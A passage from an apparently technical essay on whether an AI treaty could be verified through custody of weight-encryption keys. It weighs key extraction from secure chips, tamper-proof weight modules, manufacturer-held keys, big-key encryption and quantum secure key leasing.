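A treaty would also need a different broker. In OPAQUE's arrangement, the broker has the content key from the start, and the developer may have it too. Because the developer is the suspect under a treaty, the broker would have to be a sealed module that generates the key itself.

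The standard's most important limit applies to every scheme of this kind. As Pogorelec reports, a valid signature cannot distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has already taken out of the hardware. Someone with a copy of $a$ can write in the approved measurement, add a temporary key made on a laptop, and sign. The broker's check gives the same result in both cases:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(m \,\|\, n \,\|\, t,\ \sigma) = \text{accept}.$$

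The verifier faces the same difficulty here as when questioning a prover, but now needs to know whether a second copy of the attestation key exists. The objection to key custody is therefore partly right, because sealed hardware moves the problem again, from the content key to the keys inside the chips. But a key inside a chip may never have existed anywhere else, and in that case anyone who wants a copy has to get past the chip's physical protections.

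### Keys taken out of real chips

Since 2025, university researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial confidential-computing systems, which let them sign false reports that passed verification. Intel and AMD replied that the attacks required physical access to the machine, and that their products are not designed to resist such attacks.

The reply is reasonable for the market these products serve. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly wants to keep its data from the cloud company's software and administrators, and locked cages and cameras deter the few employees who could tamper with the machine. Under a treaty, the prover owns the building, the cages and the cameras, and Gloria Z considers key extraction comparatively easy in that setting.

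Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial AI chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. In their draft standard, they call for tamper protection around the computing cores and the memory, where the weights are unencrypted during use. They add that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. A flaw in another company's processor could therefore expose weights on an NVIDIA GPU. Such hardware features take years to develop, so a government that wants them in a treaty has to ask for them long before it signs.

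### Are chips easier to count than keys?

If hardware worked as described, the verifier could check that all the devices are genuine, counted and intact instead of looking for a hidden key. Hardware helps most with counting. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips suit verification because, unlike data and algorithms, they can't be duplicated at will. A few companies, including TSMC, NVIDIA and the equipment maker ASML, dominate the supply chain. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip.

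Governments have nevertheless lost track of many AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under American export controls. But a verifier of key custody needs to count only the chips on the agreed list, which is far easier than counting all of a country's computing power. A smuggled chip can't decrypt the model unless a module has wrapped the content key for it.

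However, the verifier can tolerate far fewer mistakes with key custody than with a limit on training. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hides 1% of its computing power. The hidden share would need about 100 days to reach $10^{24}$ operations, a threshold for training in a draft treaty by MIRI. One hidden GPU would need more than 30 years, so a limit on training can still work if the verifier misses a single chip. But one compromised chip is enough to defeat key custody, because a prover that opens a listed chip and copies its device key can unwrap the content key and run the model on any other chips it has.

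Counting also doesn't show that a chip is intact. Someone could take a chip to a laboratory in March and return it to its rack in April, and its serial number would still match. Suppose the prover has opened one chip out of 10,000 and a close examination would always reveal this. Inspectors who examine 100 chips have a 1% chance of finding it, and they would have to examine 9,900 to reach 99%. Even if they found it, they would learn only that a key had probably leaked, and they couldn't undo the leak.

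The seal therefore has to destroy the key before anyone can reach it, not just show that someone broke in. O'Gara and colleagues list protection this strong against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Until engineers solve it, a verifier could approve only a few dozen chips and watch them constantly. That would work for a model that two governments run jointly for research, but not for one that serves millions of customers.

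### A module for the whole model

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more ambitious device, a tamper-proof secure weight module. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped rank the most important work in AI security, and the module came eighth. It did not make their separate list of the ten most cost-effective projects.

The module would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would support only the fixed operations needed to run a model, with no operating system or general-purpose instructions. Write-once storage would hold the weights, and fixed pathways would connect it to a separate area for inputs and outputs. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything else.

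*AI Security Priorities* contrasts this with even the most advanced TEE systems, which depend on dozens of components. A flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Existing hardware security modules are much simpler than TEE systems, but they only perform cryptographic operations, whereas the new module would contain the equivalent of a whole GPU. Because the new module would have a small set of functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that no command releases the weights. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

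The paper suggests using secure weight modules in multilateral verification. They would help key custody by keeping the key and the decrypted weights behind a single seal, so the verifier would not have to follow both through processors, memory and cables, as it does with ordinary hardware.

But the proposed chip can only run models, so training would happen elsewhere and Barnett's deletion problem would remain. A customer who collects enough of the module's answers can also use them to train a similar model, and *AI Security Priorities* treats this as an unsolved problem for many uses.

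The module also has yet to be developed. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, was not written with attacks by states explicitly in scope, and leading firms estimate that resistance to them will take 18 months to four years to develop. The paper proposes letting owners update the module's built-in software. Any update could add a way to export the key, so under a treaty both governments would have to approve each one.

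### The maker's copy

Hardware that never releases its key offers no protection against someone who had the key before the chip left the factory. Gloria Z says that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA generate the keys and fuse them into their chips, and considers this the hardest part of the hardware to accept. A maker could store the 256-bit device keys of a million chips in 32 megabytes. An honest maker can't prove it has no such record, for the same reason an honest prover can't prove it has no second key.

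Which side should worry depends on which government the maker answers to, as it does with modules that make predictable keys. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the leading companies are mostly in countries allied with the United States. The concentration that makes chips easy to count therefore also gives China a reason to distrust those chips. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would likely be unacceptable.

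One remedy is to publish the design. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the security part of a chip, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain open designs of this kind. Both governments could study one and check that it has no command for exporting a key. Gloria Z concedes that manufacturing is still opaque, so a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it.

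Joint inspection could address part of that. Each government would choose finished chips at random, cut them open and compare them with the design. If one chip in 100 had an altered circuit and the laboratory could recognise it, examining 459 chips would give a 99% chance of finding at least one. Inspection would work against a change to a whole production run, but it would probably miss a single altered chip. It also couldn't reveal whether a computer in the factory had recorded each key. Gloria Z objects that if an auditor is given access to the factory, people have to trust the auditor instead. This is less of a problem between two rivals, because each can send its own experts.

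The most direct remedy is to create the device keys after delivery, when the chips are out of the maker's hands and inspectors from both sides are present. The factory then has no keys to record. It could still have built the chip to choose predictable ones, but the verifier can guard against this by adding a secret number of its own:

1. The chip draws a secret number $a$ and announces $A = g^a$.
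2. The verifier's inspector draws a secret number $b$ and gives it to the chip over a private cable.
3. The chip uses $a + b$ as its private key. The inspector checks that its public key is

$$g^{a+b} = A\,g^b.$$

A maker that can predict $a$ still doesn't know $b$, and the verifier doesn't know $a$. The chip has to announce $A$ first, or it could choose an $a$ that cancels out $b$. Like Elgamal's encryption, the method depends on a mathematical problem that a quantum computer could solve. The method also can't stop a dishonest chip from leaking the finished key later, for example in the hidden part of a signature.

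Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips. The manufacturer doesn't choose the key but might still be able to read it while testing the chip. Gloria Z also suggests using keys from several parties to spread trust. A server could contain two attestation chips, one from each country, and the broker could require both signatures, so that neither country's manufacturer could forge a report alone. Both governments would still have to trust whoever made the AI processor, because it runs the model on unencrypted weights.

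## Can a key be made harder to hide or impossible to copy?

A key in sealed hardware would be easy to copy if it leaked, so the verifier has to trust the seal. Cryptographers have also tried to change the key itself, either by making it too large to leak unnoticed or by storing it in a quantum state, which nobody can copy.

### Making a short key costly to share

The first idea came from efforts to prevent piracy. A company that sells encrypted films has to give every customer a key, and a dishonest customer can pass on a 32-byte key far more easily than a film. *Digital Signets* (Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor, 1996) proposed a scheme in which a pirate must either give away something short that reveals sensitive personal information, such as a credit card number, or send out roughly as much data as the legitimate broadcast.

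The scheme depends on incompressible functions. Such a function turns a short input into a long output, and nobody can pass on the output in a much shorter form without giving away the input. *Digital Signets* began the study of these functions. A later paper, *Efficient Trace and Revoke Schemes*, combined them with ways to identify the customers whose keys went into a pirate decoder and to cancel those keys without publishing the customers' private details.

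This deterrent works only if copying a key means giving it to somebody else. It might stop an official from selling the key to a model, but a government that hides a key from inspectors keeps it for itself, so nobody else would see a credit card number embedded in it. Dwork and colleagues point out that, without tamper-proof hardware, a legitimate user can always capture the decrypted content. A verifier would need a key that has no short version.

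### Reading a huge key at random positions

*Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) proposes making a user's key enormously long to try to stop malware from sending it to an outsider. Adi Shamir, the inventor of secret sharing, made a similar suggestion at a security conference in 2013. He wanted Coca-Cola to keep its secret in a terabyte file instead of a kilobyte one, because malware can usually send data out only slowly.

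Reading a terabyte for every message would be far too slow, so each message uses only a few parts of the key:

1. The sender draws a short random number $R$ for the message.
2. A hash function turns $R$ into a list of positions in the big key.
3. The sender reads the big key at those positions and joins the results into a subkey $J$.
4. A hash of $R$ and $J$ gives a session key of ordinary length, which encrypts the message.
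5. The sender publishes $R$ along with the ciphertext. Anyone who has the big key can read the same positions and derive the same session key.

A thief who steals part of the big key doesn't yet know which positions later messages will use. Suppose the thief has 90% of the key's blocks and the next message uses 500 of them. The chance of having all 500 is

$$0.9^{500} \approx 2^{-76},$$

or about one in $8 \times 10^{22}$.

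If each position holds only one bit, a thief does better to steal an approximate copy of the whole key than to steal some of the bits exactly. Suppose the thief can get out only a tenth as much data as the key contains. Stealing a tenth of the bits and guessing the rest gives the right answer about 55% of the time. An approximate copy of the same size, made with an error-correcting code, is right about 68% of the time at every position. Over 500 positions, this raises the chance of success from $2^{-431}$ to $2^{-274}$, which is still hopeless. The paper's main result is a proof that no thief can do much better.

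*Defending Against Key Exfiltration* (Bellare and Dai, 2017) made the method faster by reading whole blocks instead of single bits. In the paper's example, malware has sent out 10 gigabytes of a 100-gigabyte key. To keep the chance of guessing a subkey below $2^{-128}$, a user needs 271 one-bit reads but only 43 reads of 512 bytes each. A disk fetches a whole block even when the user wants one bit, so reading blocks is about six times faster.

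A large key restores the defences that depend on size. A prover could leak about one kilobit a day by faking hardware failures. At that rate, leaking a tenth of a one-terabyte key would take over two million years.

### One file needs only one short key

This protection covers messages that the sender encrypts after the theft. But a developer may encrypt a model's weights only once, with an $R$ that never changes. Anyone with proper access to the big key can then derive the session key for that file, copy its 32 bytes, and decrypt the weights later without the terabyte-sized big key.

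Bellare and Dai describe a badly designed scheme with the same weakness. It hashes the entire big key down to 256 bits and encrypts everything with the result, so malware only needs to send out those 256 bits, however long the big key is. Proper big-key encryption avoids this by choosing new positions in the key for every message, but that doesn't help if there is only one message.

The developer could cut the file into pieces and give each piece its own $R$. A cheat would then have to keep one 32-byte session key for every piece. For the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3, this gives:

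| Size of each piece | Number of pieces | Session keys that a cheat must keep |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1 | 32 bytes |
| 1 gigabyte | 1,560 | 50 kilobytes |
| 1 megabyte | 1.56 million | 50 megabytes |
| 4 kilobytes | 390 million | 12.5 gigabytes |
| 32 bytes | 49 billion | 1.56 terabytes |

Splitting the weights into smaller pieces makes them take more work to decrypt. With 4-kilobyte pieces and 43 reads for each, a chip would have to fetch about 8.6 terabytes from the big key to decrypt 1.56 terabytes of weights. In the last row, the session keys are as long as the file, so the developer might as well use a long key directly.

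Big keys are better suited to proving identity than to locking a single file. Bellare and Dai improved a login scheme in which the user carries a 100-gigabyte secret key on a USB stick. Every login uses a fresh challenge, so stealing one short answer is of little use. In a preliminary version, the exchange took a few seconds. An approved chip could prove its identity to a verifier in a similar way, and leaking its key through a narrow channel would be very slow. But every chip would need 100 gigabytes of tamper-proof storage, and a government that had opened a chip in its own laboratory could take as long as it needed to copy the whole key.

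Later systems combine a very large secret key with a small public key, according to the summary of *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022). A developer could encrypt a content key for a chip that held such a secret key. But decryption reads only small parts of the secret key, and the ciphertext determines which parts. A cheat could therefore keep only the parts needed to decrypt one ciphertext, or just the 32-byte content key inside it.

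### A key as long as the file

The oldest way to use a long key is the one-time pad. The key $K$ is a random string as long as the weights $W$, and the encrypted file is

$$C = W \oplus K.$$

A truly random key as long as the weights can't be compressed, and there is no session key that a cheat could keep instead. An egress limit would slow the removal of this key as much as the removal of the weights, and a proof of secure erasure would be as likely to reveal a hidden terabyte of key as a hidden terabyte of weights.

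The verifier must know that $K$ is truly random, because a good cipher can expand a 32-byte seed into a terabyte that passes every known test of randomness. A prover who made $K$ this way could show the inspectors a terabyte key and hide the seed.

A prover could expand a long key from a short seed and keep a hidden copy of only the seed. The two sides can prevent this by making the long key jointly, as they could with a short one. The prover supplies $P$, the verifier supplies $V$, and the key is $K = P \oplus V$. If the verifier draws $V$ from physical noise and feeds it into the sealed device, a hidden copy of $K$ requires a full-length copy of $V$, even if the prover expanded $P$ from a seed.

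Anyone who obtains both $K$ and $C$ can still save space by decrypting the weights, quantizing them and keeping the smaller file. The hidden file then only has to be as large as the smallest version of the model worth running, as with file custody. The long key therefore leaves the verifier in the same position as without encryption.

It also gives up some of the benefits of a short key. A chip has to fetch a byte of key for every byte of weights, which doubles the traffic from memory, and the key is far too large to stay inside the processor as Naskar's 32-byte key does. But making it, like making a short key, is much easier to watch than making weights. A generator that produced a gigabyte per second would need 26 minutes to make a key for Kimi K3.

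### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

A classical key can be copied whatever its length. Quantum keys are different because of how qubits, the quantum version of bits, behave. A qubit can be in the state $|0\rangle$, in the state $|1\rangle$ or in a superposition of the two, such as

$$|+\rangle = \frac{|0\rangle + |1\rangle}{\sqrt 2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad |-\rangle = \frac{|0\rangle - |1\rangle}{\sqrt 2}.$$

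Measuring whether such a qubit is 0 or 1 gives a random answer and leaves the qubit in the state found, so the plus or minus sign is lost. A different measurement, in the Hadamard basis, tells $|+\rangle$ from $|-\rangle$ with certainty but gives a random answer for $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. No single measurement can reliably identify all four states.

Suppose somebody builds a machine that copies $|0\rangle$ into $|0\rangle|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|1\rangle|1\rangle$. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine treats a superposition by acting on each part separately. If it receives $|+\rangle$, it therefore produces

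$$\frac{|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle}{\sqrt 2}.$$

But two copies of $|+\rangle$ would be

$$|+\rangle|+\rangle = \frac{|0\rangle|0\rangle + |0\rangle|1\rangle + |1\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle}{2},$$

which is a different state. A machine that copies 0 and 1 correctly must fail on $|+\rangle$, so no machine can copy every state. Physicists published this result, the no-cloning theorem, in 1982. It applies to a state that the copier doesn't know. Someone who knows that a qubit is in the state $|+\rangle$ can prepare as many more as they like.

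### Deleting a message with proof

Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this behaviour in 2020 to let the recipient of an encrypted message prove its deletion. After a valid proof, even someone who learns the decryption key can't read the message. Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Yamakawa (2023), in *Publicly Verifiable Deletion from Minimal Assumptions*, describe a simple version for a message of one bit:

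1. The sender prepares a row of qubits that each carry a random bit. Some carry it as $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$, the others as $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$.
2. The sender combines the message with all the bits of the plus-or-minus qubits by XOR. An ordinary ciphertext contains the result and a list of which qubits are which.
3. A recipient with the decryption key learns which qubits to measure in the Hadamard basis, and so recovers the message.
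4. A recipient who wants to delete the message instead measures every qubit as 0 or 1 and returns the results. This destroys the plus and minus signs that hid the message.
5. The sender checks the results for the qubits that really were 0 or 1.

In this version, only someone who knows the sender's secret choices can check the deletion. The paper adds digital signatures so that anybody can. Two governments might use this to prove to other countries that they had destroyed a spare copy of a content key unopened. It wouldn't help with a copy that somebody had already opened.

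### A leased key, step by step

Kitagawa and Nishimaki (2022), in *Functional Encryption with Secure Key Leasing*, applied the idea to decryption keys. In secure key leasing, an owner lends out a key as a quantum state and later gets proof that the borrower can no longer use it. Kitagawa and Nishimaki wanted an alternative to ordinary revocation, which has the same weakness as key rotation if old encrypted files survive.

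*A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2025) presents a scheme that works with any standard public-key encryption that resists quantum computers. In this scheme, the verifier is the lender and the prover is the borrower.

1. For each of $N$ positions, the verifier makes two ordinary key pairs with private keys $s_0$ and $s_1$, and publishes the public keys. At about half the positions, chosen at random, it puts both private keys into a superposition

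$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\Big(|0\rangle|s_0\rangle + (-1)^x\,|1\rangle|s_1\rangle\Big),$$

where $x$ is a secret random bit that sets the sign. Every other position holds just one of its two private keys. The verifier gives the prover all the qubits without revealing which positions are which.

2. To encrypt a message of $N$ bits, a sender encrypts each bit twice, once with each public key for that position.
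3. To decrypt, the prover's quantum computer runs the decryption program on the qubits. In a superposition, both private keys act at once and give the same bit. Reading that bit doesn't show which key produced it, so the superposition survives and the prover can use the key again.
4. To delete the key, the prover measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis. At each position, this gives one bit $e$ from the first qubit and a string $d$ from the rest. The prover sends all these results to the verifier as a certificate.
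5. The verifier looks only at the positions that held superpositions and checks that

$$e = x \oplus d\cdot(s_0 \oplus s_1).$$

The dot means multiplying the strings bit by bit and adding the results, where an even total counts as 0 and an odd total as 1.

An honest prover always passes. In the Hadamard measurement, both halves of the superposition contribute to every possible result, each with a plus or minus sign. If a result satisfies the equation, the signs agree and the contributions add together. If it doesn't, the contributions cancel and that result never occurs.

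In a toy example with $s_0 = 101$, $s_1 = 011$ and $x = 0$, the two keys differ in their first two bits, so $s_0 \oplus s_1 = 110$. The measurement gives a random $d$, which determines $e$. If $d = 100$, then $e$ is 1, and if $d = 111$, then $e$ is 0.

### The odds for a cheat

A dishonest prover wants to keep a working key and still send a valid certificate. The obvious way is to measure the qubits as 0 or 1. At a position with a superposition, the prover gets either $s_0$ or $s_1$, which is an ordinary private key that decrypts messages at that position. The prover can then copy this key freely.

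But the measurement has destroyed the sign, and with it every trace of $x$. The correct $e$ depends on $x$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so whatever the cheat sends is right half the time. If the verifier checks $n$ such positions, the chance of passing them all is

$$\Pr[\text{cheat passes}] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{-n}.$$

For 128 checks, this is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. Because the verifier checks only about half the positions, it needs about 256 of them.

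A cheat might instead measure only 40 of the 256 positions in this way and delete the rest honestly. The cheat doesn't know which positions the verifier will check, so each measured position has a three-in-four chance of going undetected, and the certificate passes about once in 100,000 attempts. Even then, the cheat can read only 40 of a new message's 256 bits.

For a classical key, there is no test that an honest prover always passes and a cheating prover almost always fails. Kitagawa and colleagues also prove that more elaborate quantum strategies have a negligible chance of success if the underlying encryption is secure.

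Their scheme builds on a simpler one in *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2023). The simpler scheme has a superposition at every position, and the borrower returns the qubits themselves. For one position, the paper proves that measuring and keeping the result is essentially the best possible attack, so nobody can succeed much more than half the time. However, the information needed to check the returned key includes both private keys at every position, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt everything. The 2025 scheme stays secure even if its checking information leaks after deletion, so a verifier could publish that information afterwards and let other governments repeat the check.

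### From one borrower to many

With 10,000 approved chips, a verifier would have to lend out thousands of keys, and borrowers might pool theirs to cheat. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu, 2025) presents leased signing keys that stay secure no matter how many the lender issues. Earlier work had done the same for decryption keys. A leased signing key might one day serve as a chip's attestation key, so that the owner of a retired chip could prove that the chip can no longer sign reports.

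Leasing a quantum key does not prevent copying. A borrower can still turn the key into an ordinary one, but can't then pass the deletion test. If a prover refused to take the test, a verifier would see the refusal but learn nothing else. Copy protection is stronger, because it prevents anyone from turning one working key into two. Known schemes for copy-protected decryption keys require indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is generally inefficient. Cryptographers don't yet know how to build a quantum-resistant version of it from well-studied assumptions.

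In many schemes, the lender needs a quantum computer to prepare the key and a way to send qubits. Others use only ordinary messages, which guide the borrower's quantum computer in building a key without revealing the key's full contents. *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (2023) makes this an interactive exchange, because otherwise an impostor could create working keys without the lender's consent. In the main design of *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (2025), the exchange needs at least two rounds, or the borrower could copy the key. If the lender sent only one message, a borrower who could build a quantum key from it could use it again to build a second, because the message is ordinary data.

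Xu and Takeuchi (2025), in *Computational Certified Deletion Property of Magic Square Game*, offer lenders with ordinary computers another method, which covers both decryption and signing. Its security depends on an unproven conjecture that a cheat's chance of success becomes negligible when the lender runs many copies of a test at once.

Quantum keys are also open to sabotage. In the leasing scheme above, an attacker could encrypt a 0 with one public key and a 1 with the other. When the prover's computer reads the decrypted bit, the result reveals which private key produced it, and the superposition collapses. An honest prover would then fail the deletion test and appear to have cheated. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the first public-key leasing schemes whose keys survive the decryption of any ciphertext,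 including a malicious one.

### How much noise a key can tolerate

Qubits are easily disturbed, but most leasing schemes assume that they are perfect. If noise spoils each position with a probability of 1%, a verifier who checks 128 positions and requires all of them to be correct would wrongly accuse an honest prover 72% of the time.

*Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption* (Xu and Takeuchi, 2026) shows that simply forgiving a few mistakes can ruin the scheme. Suppose the sender protects a one-bit message against noise by repeating it at every position, and the verifier forgives one wrong result. A cheater can delete every position except one, make up a result for the one they kept, and pass every time. They can then use that position to decrypt any later message.

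Their solution, the first error-tolerant scheme for public-key encryption, spreads the message over the positions with a more economical error-correcting code. Let the code turn $M$ message bits into $N$ bits, one for each position, and let the verifier check a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the positions and accept errors in a fraction $\delta$ of those. The scheme is secure if $M > \varepsilon N$ and

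$$N(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-h(\delta)\big) > N - M,$$

where $h(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$ measures the uncertainty that the errors introduce. The right-hand side is the redundancy that the code adds. Redundancy helps an honest prover correct errors, but it also helps a cheat fill in missing bits. If the verifier checks half the positions and $M$ is three quarters of $N$, it can forgive errors in up to 11% of the positions it checks. The repeated one-bit message breaks the first condition.

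Even with this tolerance, the hardware would have to be very good. If each private key is only 256 bits long, each position needs 257 qubits, and 256 positions need about 66,000. The check at a position depends on average on 129 of the 257 measured bits, which are $e$ and the bits of $d$ where the two private keys differ. To keep errors below 11% of positions, each of these bits must have less than about a one in a thousand chance of error over the whole time in storage and the final measurement.

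A prover would have to store these qubits for the length of the agreement, possibly years, and run a decryption program on them in superposition whenever it used the key. Xu and Takeuchi say that errors are an obstacle to making key leasing practical. They avoid designs that use only ordinary messages, because these need a precise calculation in superposition that would be hard to do in current experiments. Their scheme adds no quantum operations to the earlier design, but it still needs a memory that can preserve the key until the prover deletes it. A treaty signed in the next few years couldn't rely on such a memory.

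### Second keys and decrypted weights

Even with better hardware, the maker of a quantum key knows which state to prepare and can prepare it again. The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent this. In the leasing scheme above, the maker also has every $s_0$ and $s_1$ as ordinary data and can decrypt messages without any qubits. If the developer under suspicion generates the key, a valid deletion certificate doesn't prove that the developer can no longer decrypt.

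If the verifier generates the leased key instead, the verifier can read whatever anyone encrypts with it. The two sides could still keep the content secret from the verifier by splitting the content key as $k = p \oplus v$ and using the leased key only to protect $v$, the half the verifier already knows. Cryptographers have also proposed one-shot signatures, in which even the maker of a quantum signing key can't make a second one for the same public key. Using them to build decryption keys that nobody can copy has so far required very strong assumptions.

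The second problem is that a quantum key decrypts ordinary data. The first time the prover uses the leased key to read $v$, it can write down those 32 bytes. It can then delete the quantum key honestly, pass the test with certainty and go on decrypting the weights. Kitagawa and colleagues guarantee only that a borrower who has deleted the key can't decrypt messages it first sees after the deletion. That helps a company keep future messages from a former employee, and it could protect later versions of a model. But it doesn't protect a model that the prover has already decrypted, or could have decrypted because the encrypted weights were circulating freely.

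To avoid this, the weights themselves would have to stay in a quantum state. Kimi K3's weights would fill about 12.5 trillion qubits, and a quantum computer would have to run the whole model on them. Even that might not be enough, because Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu note that neither leasing nor copy protection is possible for a function that somebody can learn by observing its answers, and people already train new models on the answers of existing ones. With ordinary weights, a quantum key would still need sealed hardware around it.
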